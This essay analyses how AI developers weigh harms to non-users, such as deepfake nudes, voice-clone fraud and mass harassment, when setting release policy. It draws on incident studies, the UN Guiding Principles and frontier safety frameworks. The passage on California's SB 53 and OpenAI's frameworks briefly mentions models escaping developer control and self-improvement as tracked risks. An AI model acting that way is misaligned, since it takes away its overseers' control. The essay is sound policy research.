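# How AI developers estimate the severity of harms to non-users when setting release policy

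## People harmed by AI systems they do not use

AI developers are the companies and research groups that build systems such as chatbots, image generators and voice synthesisers. Before making a system available, a developer sets a release policy, which determines who may have the system, in what form, with which restrictions and when. The developer bases this policy partly on a forecast of harm, including harm to non-users, who are people the system affects although they did not choose to interact with it. Examples include a woman whose face someone pastes into a pornographic video and a father who pays a caller because the caller sounds like his son.

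*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) takes its definitions of harm and risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Harm is "an outcome negatively affecting people and their interests", and risk is "the magnitude and likelihood of harm". Severity is the magnitude of a harm, meaning how bad it is if it happens. Likelihood is the probability of the harm, or its expected frequency, over a stated period. The period matters because a chance of one in a hundred per week comes to about four in ten over a year, if the weeks are independent.

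A likely harm can be much less severe than an unlikely one. Suppose a voice tool leads to ten frauds of $50 every month and one fraud of $200,000 every few years. A developer that calls either kind "low risk" hasn't said whether it means the fraud is unlikely or the loss is small.

### The choices in a release policy

A developer has at least five options when deciding on a release and can combine several of them, so the decision is seldom a simple yes or no.

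- It can withhold the model or the feature and keep it for internal work.
- It can stage access, with a few hundred testers first, then subscribers, then everyone, and a pause at each step to look for misuse. The non-users whom early misuse hurts are part of that trial, though nobody enrolled them.
- It can ship the product with a feature disabled. A voice tool might offer stock voices but no cloning, and an image editor might refuse photographs of real people.
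- It can check its customers: ask for identity papers, require a recording in which the speaker agrees to the cloning, or sell only to businesses it has vetted.
- It can publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it on a private machine.

A developer can suspend an account or switch off a feature, but once it publishes a model's weights, it cannot retrieve the copies or stop people from removing the model's refusals. Li and colleagues looked at incidents involving "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Every tool they could identify ran on an open model such as Stable Diffusion. They also conjecture that open models underlie most of the worst applications, but public reports often leave unclear whether a model was open or closed.

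### Who counts as a non-user

A user knowingly operates an AI system and is often not the customer who pays for it. When a hospital buys software that drafts medical notes, the hospital is the customer, the doctor is the user, and the patient whose chart ends up with the wrong dose is the non-user. The public is a looser category. A flood of fake news pictures may leave everybody a little less willing to believe a real one, though no particular person can point to an injury of their own. A developer may well want to count this diffuse harm, but will need different methods from those that suit harm to identifiable people.

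Li and colleagues make nearly the same distinction in different terms. Their "interacting stakeholders", who deal with the system directly and intentionally, are individual end users, organisations that use it, and its developers and deployers. Their "non-interacting stakeholders" are individuals beyond the end user, organisations beyond the end user (such as a magazine that unknowingly receives machine-written stories), communities such as visual artists, and society. The non-user corresponds to the individual beyond the end user. A total for all non-interacting stakeholders therefore covers organisations, communities and society as well as injured people.

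*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) separates the "AI actor", an organisation that provides or deploys a system, from the "AI subject", the person, group or organisation that its use affects. Two of the paper's examples involve Alphabet in November 2024. In one, the Gemini chatbot told a student to die. In the other, independent news outlets in Turkey lost 60–80% of their traffic after Google changed its search algorithms. The student and the outlets are all AI subjects, but the student was using the chatbot, so the term covers users as well as non-users. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported incidents, distinguish developer, deployer and "harmed / nearly harmed party", which also does not separate users from non-users. A model report form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) comes closer to separating them, with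 a required field for the affected parties that gives "users, non-users" as examples.

The label "non-user" describes a person's part in a particular harm. Suppose a woman who uses a chatbot every day discovers that a former classmate has made a fake nude of her with an image generator. She is a user of the chatbot and a non-user of the generator. If the classmate had instead made the image with the same chatbot, through their own account, she would still be a non-user with respect to that harm, because nothing she did with the product caused it and she could not have avoided it by using the product differently or never signing up. A developer that classifies people by whether they hold an account will misclassify her, and it will misclassify more people as its product spreads.

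Whether someone counts as a user also depends on their intention. A person who answers a call from a cloned voice may interact with it directly for ten minutes, but they believe they are talking to a relative and have not chosen to use an AI system, so they count as a non-user.

A single incident can also harm both users and non-users. In their conference talk *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li and Bickersteth (2025) discuss the case of Zachariah Crabill, a Colorado Springs attorney who filed a motion citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They record two failures, the system's false output and the lawyer's improper use of it. The injured parties they list are Crabill, as the end user, and his client, as a non-user.

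Release policy cannot prevent some harms to non-users. Li and Bickersteth also list OpenAI's transcription of more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4, which they code as a harm to individuals beyond the end user. Any loss to the people who made those videos happened during training, before there was a product to restrict.

### Three test cases

Three invented cases make it easier to see what a definition or a method does in practice.

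A classmate runs an ordinary picture from a 15-year-old's social media page through an image tool and posts the fake nude in a group chat at their school.

A scammer uses AI to clone a person's voice from a video clip, then calls that person's retired grandparent. Posing as the grandchild, the scammer tearfully asks for money after a car accident, and the grandparent wires $8,000.

A local official votes for an unpopular measure. Over the following week, one angry resident sends the official a thousand abusive messages, all different, written with a text generator.

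Each case involves a different product feature (photo editing, voice cloning, text generation), so each would come up in a different release decision. The telephone case involves two non-users, since someone used the grandchild's voice in a crime without the grandchild's knowledge. In all three cases, somebody means to do harm. A method that handles these cases well may still handle accidents badly, like the wrong dose in the patient's chart.

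### Gravity, scope and remediability

Human rights policy addressed the severity of harm that businesses do to outsiders well before generative AI. In June 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which John Ruggie, the Secretary-General's special representative, had developed over six years. The Principles are not legally binding. They set out the conduct expected of every business, whatever its size or sector, and according to their commentary, some small firms can also have severe impacts. Under Principle 17, a company may include human rights due diligence in its ordinary risk management, provided that it considers risks to the people whose rights are at stake as well as risks to itself.

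According to the commentary on Principle 14, the severity of an impact depends on its "scale, scope and irremediable character". *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a United Nations guide to the Principles, explains the three terms.

- Scale means gravity, or how deeply the impact hurts each person. English readers tend to hear a headcount in the word "scale", and "gravity", which is the guide's own gloss, avoids that.
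- Scope is the number of people whom the impact affects or will affect, including those who feel it only after a delay.
- Irremediable character refers to the limits on restoring people to a position at least equivalent to the one they had before. The positive form of the idea is remediability. Money counts towards it only so far as money can actually restore someone.

The test cases differ on each component. The retired person lost $8,000, and a refund would restore the savings, though perhaps not the person's willingness to answer the telephone. The harm to the 15-year-old cannot be undone, because classmates can keep copies of the image and cannot be made to forget it. The harm to the official is harder to judge. Any one of the thousand messages may be trivial, but together they may not be, and the damage becomes difficult to reverse if the official resigns over it.

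Each of these events is small in scope, with one or two people directly hurt. But under the guide, an impact needs only one of the three characteristics to count as severe, so a grave or irreparable injury qualifies even if it affects only one person.

A developer can measure the scope of a harm per incident, such as the number of people one fake nude hurts, or per period of release, such as the number of people hurt by a year of releasing the image tool. The yearly figure already includes how often the harm happens, so a developer that puts it into a severity estimate and then multiplies by the yearly number of incidents counts frequency twice. To avoid this, the developer has to choose one unit before estimating anything.

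Under Principle 24, a company that cannot address all its impacts at once should begin with those that are most severe or that delay would make irremediable. The guide's example is a group of unfairly dismissed workers. If the remedy takes too long, they may move away to find other jobs, and reinstatement is then not much use to them. The harm from a fake image in a school group chat becomes harder to remedy even sooner, because each hour allows more copies.

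The rule sets the order in which a company addresses its impacts. The company must still respond to the lesser impacts once it has dealt with the worst, and "severe" is judged relative to the company's other impacts. The guide also puts severity ahead of probability, so a low probability alone cannot justify giving less priority to work against a severe impact. This is hard to reconcile with the usual practice of multiplying likelihood by severity.

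The Principles set out the order in which a company should address harms, and they call on it to prevent harm that it would cause or contribute to. But they don't define levels of severity, as some later documents do. A product team can use the Principles to rank the fake nude above the $8,000 fraud, but it can't determine from that ranking alone whether either harm is bad enough to hold back a feature.

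### What the reported incidents contain

The importance of harm to non-users depends partly on how common it is. Li and colleagues offer the most direct evidence. They took reports from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), and filtered them by hand for cases in which generative AI was at fault, which left 499 incidents. They did not use the OECD's incident monitor because software curates it and its definition of an incident is broader.

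Two of the researchers then coded every incident on four attributes: the type of output (text, image, audio, video or a mixture), who suffered the harm, what the harm was, and which failures contributed. They trained together on a random tenth of the data, coded the rest independently and discussed each disagreement until they agreed. They could assign each incident up to two kinds of injured party, up to two harms and any number of failures.

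Two of the coders' conventions affect the totals. When a report did not establish whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed the worst case. For example, they coded an incident in which a chatbot had persuaded a user to euthanise a dog as if the advice had been wrong. When an incident involved more than two harms, they kept the two most severe, judging severity by the size of the injured party and the magnitude of the possible harm, but not by whether the harm could be remedied. A harm to society could therefore displace a harm to one person, so the count may omit some individual victims.

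Most of the incidents harmed non-interacting stakeholders. Li and colleagues call this share the ["overwhelming majority"] in the preprint of their paper, but they show the split in a bar chart without printed totals. The largest category, with 178 cases, was harm to autonomy, which covers impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness. All but one of these cases harmed individuals or organisations beyond the end user. Only reputational harms tended to fall on the people interacting with the system.

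Counts for the harms in the three test cases vary widely. The coders found 108 instances of impersonation or identity theft, 52 of financial loss, 46 of sexualisation, and 12 of harassment, abuse or intimidation. The harassment count may reflect news coverage as much as the actual amount of harassment, since a thousand unpleasant emails to a local official are less newsworthy than a deepfake. The coders also found 9 instances of physical harm, 5 of which were deaths.

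The most common failure was malicious use, with 198 cases, or about 40% of the incidents. Li and colleagues define this as a bad actor using generative AI to help harm others through fraud, disinformation, defamation, sexual images or attacks on security. The next most common use-related failure was undisclosed or unwelcome use, with 80 cases. Failure of the product's own safety guardrails accounted for 13. Among people who were interacting with the system, by contrast, harm most often came from hallucination, the confident statement of something false.

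Li and colleagues conclude that evaluations of a model's capabilities mostly address harm to the people who interact with it. To learn about harm to everyone else, a developer has to study how people use the system, and Li and colleagues expect that even this will probably not be enough. For example, a voice cloner that reproduces a voice perfectly passes its capability test, but a scammer can use it to take $8,000 from a retired person.

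By contrast, an earlier study of 639 incidents across all kinds of AI found that the vast majority harmed the person directly interacting with the system, mostly without malice (De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues, 2024, as reported by Li and colleagues). Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI itself. In support, they cite a study of speech generators by Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024), in which most harms fell on someone other than the person operating the generator.

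The explanation is plausible, since a tool that produces a stranger's face or voice is easier to use against that stranger than a product recommender is. But the speech study covers only 35 incidents, and the two larger studies differ in method as well as subject. The earlier one used language models to classify incidents, while Li and colleagues classified them by hand. A disagreement over who counts as "interacting" could change how many cases are classified. For example, a driver stopped after a camera misreads a number plate is a user under a loose definition but not under a strict one. It is hard to know how much of the gap is real without recoding both collections under one definition.

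Neither collection is a representative sample. Li and colleagues warn that sensational and easily understood events, such as deepfake impersonation, are probably over-reported. Problems inside a developer's own design and testing probably go under-reported, because companies have little incentive to publicise them. People who use AI at work against the rules hide it. Both collections also define an incident as a single event, so they rarely include slow harms. Some of these, such as addiction, isolation and the loss of critical thinking through over-reliance, may fall mainly on users, in which case counting them would narrow the gap between users and non-users.

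TIME reported in January 2026 that incidents arising from people's own interaction with AI, including cases of "ChatGPT psychosis", had risen in 2025, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination had fallen. An undated MIT overview, which uses a language model to classify incidents, tags about half of them as "intentional". The most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos.

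The 499 incidents show that generative AI regularly harms non-users, often through deliberate acts, but they do not give the rate of harm. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that risk cannot be measured from incident databases without knowing how widely people use the systems and what share of incidents is reported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) applies the same caution to a newer collection of 1,331 child-related incidents, using "prevalence" only for frequency within the collection. A developer would need further evidence to estimate from the 46 cases of sexualisation how many 15-year-olds its image tool would affect.

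### Consent, benefit and exit

Even if users and non-users suffered equally, a developer would have reason to treat them separately, because users have agreed to something. That agreement may be weak, since few people read terms of service and some users are children, but a user at least knows the system exists and can decide how far to trust it. The 15-year-old made no decision about the image tool.

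Li and colleagues describe a breakdown in accountability. Ordinarily, whoever chooses the benefits of a technology also takes on its risks. In their account, generative AI gives users the benefits at relatively little risk to themselves, while people who never chose to take part bear most of the harm. The claim about who benefits is a reasonable assumption, but it has weaker evidence than the claim about who is harmed, because incident reports record harms and not benefits.

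The claim that non-users get no benefit is also too strong for some products. A patient benefits when a doctor's software catches an error, and the 15-year-old may do homework with a chatbot from the same company whose image tool made the fake. But non-users do not benefit from the particular use that harms them. In malicious use, the two people's interests are directly opposed, because the user benefits by harming the other person.

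A subscriber harmed by a product can cancel, and the developer sees the cancellation in its revenue. Harm to non-users does not produce this signal. If a caller uses an AI product to defraud a retired person of $8,000, the victim has no subscription to cancel, and the caller has good reason to renew. Retention and satisfaction figures, which companies normally read as signs of a good product, can therefore improve as the harm grows. A developer that relies on them will miss the harm to non-users and may even mistake it for success.

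Non-users can complain, sue or go to the press, but Li and colleagues call these routes indirect and inefficient. They conclude that developers rarely have an incentive to test for harm to non-users unless an external body provides one. They note that the US Take It Down Act, which addresses the spread of non-consensual intimate images, still leaves the burden of removal on the victim. Warning labels on AI products also offer limited protection, since non-users are unlikely to see them.

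The Guiding Principles offer non-users a partial substitute for being able to stop using a product. Principle 18 calls on companies to consult the people they may affect, or independent experts or civil society groups when they cannot. Principle 29 calls for complaint channels open to anyone a business may harm, including non-customers. An AI developer could do both before and after a release. But a complaint channel helps only people who know which company to complain to, and the 15-year-old whose image is on a classmate's phone most likely does not know which company's model made it.

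## Thresholds set at mass death or billion-dollar loss

The Guiding Principles rank harms but set no level at which a harm should hold back a product. Some of the largest AI developers have set one, but only for disasters. They publish it in frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies for testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities and responding when a test finds one. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of companies promised to write such policies, and twelve of them did. Several of these policies include a catastrophe threshold, a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage below which the policy does not apply.

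### OpenAI's two thresholds

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that create new risks of "severe harm", which a footnote defines as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or "hundreds of billions ...". The first version, from December 2023, used the same dollar figure but referred to "many individuals" instead of thousands of people.

OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria.

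- Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible scenario reaches the threshold.
- Net new: people could not already bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or cannot escape it because no feasible remedy exists.

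In April 2025 three areas met all five: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself.

OpenAI uses the severity figure mainly at the start of the process, to choose which areas to track. For each area, staff write a threat model, an account of how someone could use the capability to cause severe harm. They then work out what level of ability would make that harm meaningfully more likely. In biology, for example, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Testers check each new model against these levels. If a model reaches "High", an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards, and the company's leadership decides whether they are good enough for release. The group has to consider the remaining risk of severe harm, but nobody has to estimate how many people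 the model might kill.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI no longer thought the framework fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version. It rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, making Astra the first OpenAI model at that level.

OpenAI's other threshold is much lower. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document announced in May 2026, explains how OpenAI's practices meet new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The systemic risks it covers include the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident".

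The figures come from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. The Act requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to follow it, but does not forbid the release of a risky model. Its definition of catastrophic risk is wider than OpenAI's summary in that it counts serious injuries as well as deaths. But it covers only cases where the model helps create a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. A fraud in which a human scammer makes the calls would not qualify, however much money was lost.

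If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework sets its threshold at least 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for money than OpenAI's legal framework does. A cyberattack that killed 300 people would count as a catastrophe under the legal framework but not under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, and describes the older Preparedness Framework as going beyond what the law requires, although the law covers smaller harms.

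### Thresholds without numbers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives no figure for "catastrophic risk". Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning, for dangers "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and addresses SB 53's numerical thresholds in separate compliance documents. The closest the policy comes to a threshold is a footnote on new chemical and biological weapons that could cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

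Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, shares four of OpenAI's criteria (all but "measurable") and also gives no numbers. It defines a catastrophic outcome as one with "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects". One of the outcomes it lists, labeled Cyber 3, is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through fraud, extortion and scams that AI has greatly scaled up. The methods listed include impersonation.

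In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, describing it in terms of "expected harm at severe scale" (Google DeepMind, 2025). Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that the company left "severe harm" undefined. They also quote xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism.

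### The people inside and outside the thresholds

The user in these scenarios is the person making the weapon or attacking the power grid. Nearly everyone who would die is a non-user, such as a hospital patient, a commuter, or someone who breathes in the pathogen. Catastrophe thresholds are therefore already a policy about harm to non-users, but they apply only when the harm is very large.

None of the three test cases comes near that level. It would take 125,000 frauds of $8,000 to reach $1 billion, and 25 million to reach $200 billion. The 15-year-old and the local official have lost no property and nobody has died, so no number of cases like theirs would reach the thresholds unless they count as injuries. OpenAI does not specify whether "grave injury" includes psychological injury. If the term does include it, a few thousand fake nudes of children could meet the severity criterion, because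 the Preparedness Framework, unlike the California law, does not require the harm to come from a single incident. They would probably still fail the "net new" criterion, since an app called DeepNude was already making fake nudes from photographs of women in 2019.

The fake nude easily meets the criterion of being instantaneous or irremediable. Under the United Nations guide, any irremediable harm is severe, but OpenAI requires a harm to meet all five criteria, so it excludes one that is grave and permanent but confined to one person.

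### What the other policies publish

OpenAI explains the high bar in the same footnote as the definition, saying that it wants the worst risks to get attention in proportion to their size and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. Meta likewise leaves harms that unfold gradually, or that someone can partly remedy, to "other safety and integrity processes". For other harms, Anthropic points to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts.

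This division of labour is sensible because testing whether a model can help make a pathogen takes specialists and laboratories, and a team that also had to consider every abusive email might do it badly. A mistake about a pathogen may also be impossible to correct. But the division works only as well as the other policies do. To match the frameworks, those policies would have to define which smaller harms count, require tests for them before release, and set the results that would stop a release.

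OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, used to cover persuasion. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company instead handles persuasion through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave; limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) described the change as a shift to terms of service and to monitoring after release. The terms prohibit certain uses, and investigations start after someone breaks them. Neither requires OpenAI to estimate, before release, how badly manipulation would hurt its targets.

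The Frontier Governance Framework brings back manipulation because European rules cover it, but takes a similar approach. OpenAI estimates severity and probability for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. For manipulation, it is "still in the early stages" and expects monitoring after deployment to work better than testing beforehand. That may be correct, since a laboratory test can reveal little about who will run an influence campaign. But it also means that OpenAI will learn about the harm only after the first targets have suffered it.

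The published test results have a different limitation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report on that model, has a chapter called "Model Safety", separate from "Preparedness", with tests covering challenging prompts, users under 18 and images. Tests like those in "Model Safety" generally count how often a model gives an answer that the company's rules forbid. The failure rate doesn't show how severe the failures are, so readers have to judge for themselves how much worse a 1% rate is on requests for sexual images of a real person than on requests for insults.

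An outright ban contains a judgment of severity, so a developer that prohibits every sexual image of a child doesn't need to estimate the damage from each one. Developers do need estimates for features that most people use harmlessly. A developer that bans fraud must still decide whether to offer voice cloning and how much to spend on checking customers, and both decisions require some idea of how much voice-cloning fraud costs its victims. OpenAI evidently grades harms internally, because its incident response plan includes a step for determining an incident's severity. The Frontier Governance Framework mentions this step but does not give the severity levels.

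### Should small losses add up?

Suppose scammers use a voice cloner to take $1,000 from each of a million people over two years. The victims lose $1 billion in total, but the losses don't meet California's billion-dollar threshold because they didn't come from a single incident.

1. A loss of $1 billion in one incident is bad enough to justify restricting a release.
2. It is bad because of what it does to the people who bear it.
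3. A million people who lose $1,000 each bear a loss of $1 billion between them.
4. Dividing a loss among many incidents does not make it any less bad for those people.

It follows that the million small frauds are also bad enough to justify restricting a release.

One reply is that a sudden loss can do damage beyond its dollar value. If $1 billion disappears from a payment system in an afternoon, shops close and people panic, which wouldn't happen if the same sum were lost gradually over two years. But a $1 billion theft from one well-insured company would also meet the threshold, with much less disruption.

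Another reply is that a developer that notices the first thousand frauds can switch off the feature before the other 999,000, whereas a single disaster gives no warning. That is a good reason to test for disasters before release and to rely more on monitoring for frauds. But it doesn't make the frauds less bad if they happen, and the developer can stop them only if it hears about them and has not published the weights.

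The single-incident condition also has a legal purpose, because it is easier to establish whether a model contributed to one event than to a million telephone calls. But it is unclear where an incident ends. If a gang used one script to steal from a million people in a week, that might count as one incident or a million.

Meta's Cyber 3 outcome covers large numbers of scams and does not require the losses to come from one event, so Meta in effect adds up losses across separate frauds. The outcome would not cover a lone scammer who clones a single voice, and Meta has no equivalent outcome for sexual images or harassment.

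Anyone who accepts adding up harms across people still has to decide whether to add dollars or well-being. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, so each dollar matters more to a person who has fewer. Suppose everyone starts with $50,000. On this assumption, a million people who lose $1,000 each lose about a quarter as much well-being in total as 20,400 people who lose $49,000 each, although each group loses about $1 billion.

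Some philosophers deny that losses to different people add up in this way. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on the arm of a man called Jones and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, his rescuers would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour to run, and his injury will not get worse if they wait, though the pain will continue. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many millions are watching. In his theory, an act is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject, and people can object to a principle only because of what it would do to an individual. A viewer who misses fifteen minutes of football has a much weaker objection than Jones, and the viewers cannot combine their objections.

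In an AI release, the 15-year-old is somewhat like Jones, and the millions of users who would enjoy a less restricted photo editor are like the viewers. On Scanlon's view, their combined enjoyment does not outweigh her injury. The comparison is imperfect because Jones is already in pain, while the developer knows only that somebody will probably get hurt. Scanlon allows people to continue useful activities that they can foresee will injure someone, if they take reasonable care. The dispute over the photo editor would then be about what counts as reasonable care.

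Scanlon's view does not support the single-incident condition. If thieves take $1,000 from each of a million bank accounts in one night, the strongest objection any victim has is to losing $1,000, the same as if the thefts had taken two years. A developer that refused to add up losses across people would have to ignore the $1 billion total in both cases and look for grave injuries to individuals, which the thresholds leave out.

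In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross defends adding up harms across people. He argues that one death is less bad than some number of slightly less serious injuries, that those are less bad than a larger number of slightly milder ones, and so on down to mild headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, enough headaches are worse than a death. Norcross points out that most people already accept such trades. For example, they reject a lower speed limit that would save lives because it would inconvenience millions of drivers.

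*How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (Alex Voorhoeve, 2014) takes a middle position. Smaller harms can add up against a larger one, but only if each is serious enough compared with it. Many lost limbs could outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could. A developer that followed this rule might let ten thousand fake nudes weigh against a death, but not ten million mildly annoying messages. The rule matches many people's intuitions, but its defenders have to explain which step in Norcross's chain fails.

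This disagreement makes less difference for the million frauds because losing $1,000, unlike missing fifteen minutes of football, is serious for some people. Among a million victims, some will miss their rent or go without medicine, and they have strong objections of their own even under Scanlon's theory. The thousand messages to the local official all reach the same person, so Scanlon's objection to adding across people doesn't apply to them.

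### Dollars per death

If the threshold's two triggers, $1 billion in losses and 50 deaths, were equally grave, each death would be equivalent to $20 million. The same calculation gives very different results for the other numerical thresholds.

| Framework | Deaths | Money | Implied value of one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | thousands | hundreds of billions | about $100 million |
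| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| xAI, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |

The figure of $100 million per death is correct only if "thousands" of deaths and "hundreds" of billions of dollars stand for the same multiple, such as 2,000 deaths and $200 billion. Other readings give figures from about $22 million (9,000 deaths and $200 billion) to $450 million (2,000 deaths and $900 billion).

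Governments also weigh deaths against money when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation uses a value of a statistical life of $13.2 million, in 2023 dollars, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to lower their chance of dying by one in 100,000, they would together pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, 50 deaths are equivalent to $660 million, so the California law's financial threshold is about one and a half times as high as its death threshold. In the Preparedness Framework, the ratio is about seven and a half. xAI's death threshold is higher than its financial one, because 100 deaths are equivalent to $1.32 billion.

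These pairs were probably not intended as exchange rates. Each trigger works alone, so the drafters could choose a round number for each without comparing them. They also had a practical reason to set the financial trigger high, because a low one would cover many costly but survivable computer failures. The NotPetya malware, for example, did about $10 billion of damage in 2017, by a White House estimate. The California law also counts 50 serious injuries in the same way as 50 deaths, which no reasonable exchange rate would do. A value drawn from small risks spread over many people may also be a poor guide to an event that kills thousands at once.

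The calculation still shows that these thresholds give a developer little help in judging smaller harms. A developer cannot scale them down, because they imply different dollar values for a life and include no value for humiliation that causes neither death nor financial loss.

### Severity without a probability

A threshold also needs a probability before a developer can use it to decide whether to release a model. A one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance of 50 deaths involve equally severe harm, but no sensible developer would treat them alike. The California definition requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

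Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, looked for such probabilities in the twelve frameworks that companies had published by late 2025. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. One group of criteria covered risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept, stated as a severity and a probability. Meta scored highest on this group with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and the other nine scored below 10%. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI some credit for putting numbers on severe harm, but they could not tell what probability of that harm it would accept. No company expressed its tolerance as severity multiplied by probability.

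These scores measure published text against a deliberately demanding standard. A company may have better methods in private, or may ignore what it has published. The scoring also involves judgment, and SaferAI had helped write one of the twelve frameworks, the one for the Emirati company G42. Several companies have since revised their documents. The assessment had found no company with a numerical standard for its safeguards, but Meta's document now includes some measurable conditions for release, such as at least 80% safe responses on a test about biological weapons. However, a minimum rate of safe responses does not limit how much harm a model may cause, and the 2026 documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta still give no maximum acceptable probability for a catastrophe.

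The assessment also found that no company documented how it sets its risk tolerances, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input. The companies have published no evidence that they asked the non-users at risk how much risk would be acceptable, although the Guiding Principles call for such consultation.

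## Graded scales for harm to individuals

The harms in the three test cases fall below the catastrophe thresholds, so a developer needs a finer severity scale to compare them. Such a scale sorts harms into ordered levels, such as negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. On a good scale, each level has an anchor, an example or number that shows raters what belongs there. Without anchors, two raters may use "severe" for very different amounts of harm.

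### What two developers publish

Anthropic announced an approach to harms of all sizes in April 2025. It covers five kinds of impact: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy (Anthropic, *Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). Staff assess them using seven factors, including likelihood, scale, duration and the populations affected (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic's New AI Harm Framework Invites Risk Nuance to Today's Models*). The company uses the five kinds as a "structured lens" rather than "a formal grading system", so there are no levels and no weights for comparing psychological harm with economic harm.

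A reviewer using this list would probably put the fake nude under psychological harm and individual autonomy, and the telephone fraud under economic and psychological harm. The list makes reviewers less likely to focus on the $8,000 and overlook the grandparent's distress. But two reviewers could agree on which headings apply and still disagree about whether to release the voice tool.

Anthropic also reports that, before it launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its tests showed the tool could help people produce and send spam, a harm to non-users. It added new detection methods and a way to switch off the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse. It does not estimate how much the spam would have harmed the people who received it.

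Microsoft's *Harms modeling* comes closer to a scale. It includes a worksheet with ten types of harm, among them emotional or psychological distress, economic loss, dignity loss, privacy loss and manipulation. For each type, a product team considers severity, scale, probability and frequency, then rates the overall potential for harm as low, moderate or high. In the published example, distress and privacy loss are rated high, dignity loss moderate and economic loss low. A note describes these ratings as "the outcome of a qualitative assessment", so they come from the team's judgment, not a formula. The worksheet doesn't define the boundary between "moderate" and "high". Microsoft's *Responsible innovation* calls the exercise an "informal framework".

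Microsoft also has an impact assessment template, in which teams list everyone with a stake in a system and the potential benefits and harms to each. Non-users appear on the list only if the team thinks of them. For security flaws in AI systems, by contrast, Microsoft publishes tables of severity levels. The levels depend partly on how easy a flaw is to exploit, so they mix severity with likelihood.

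### From categories to levels

Researchers who classify past incidents have gone further than the companies. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University developed a framework that separates tangible harms, such as injury, from intangible ones, such as loss of privacy. CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* left the severity and spread of harm to future versions of the framework.

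In *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, took ten categories of harm based on CSET's and gave each a severity scale, with numerical criteria where possible. He then had a language model rate the reports in the AI Incident Database. The model first summarised each incident and identified the harms in a structured list. In a separate step, it rated their severity from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes.

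Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from the one a human would give, which is a large error on a five-point scale. Disagreements were more common in categories that depend on the meaning of words, such as offensive content, than in those that depend on numbers, such as financial loss. Severity ratings for fake nudes and harassment are therefore probably less reliable than those for financial loss.

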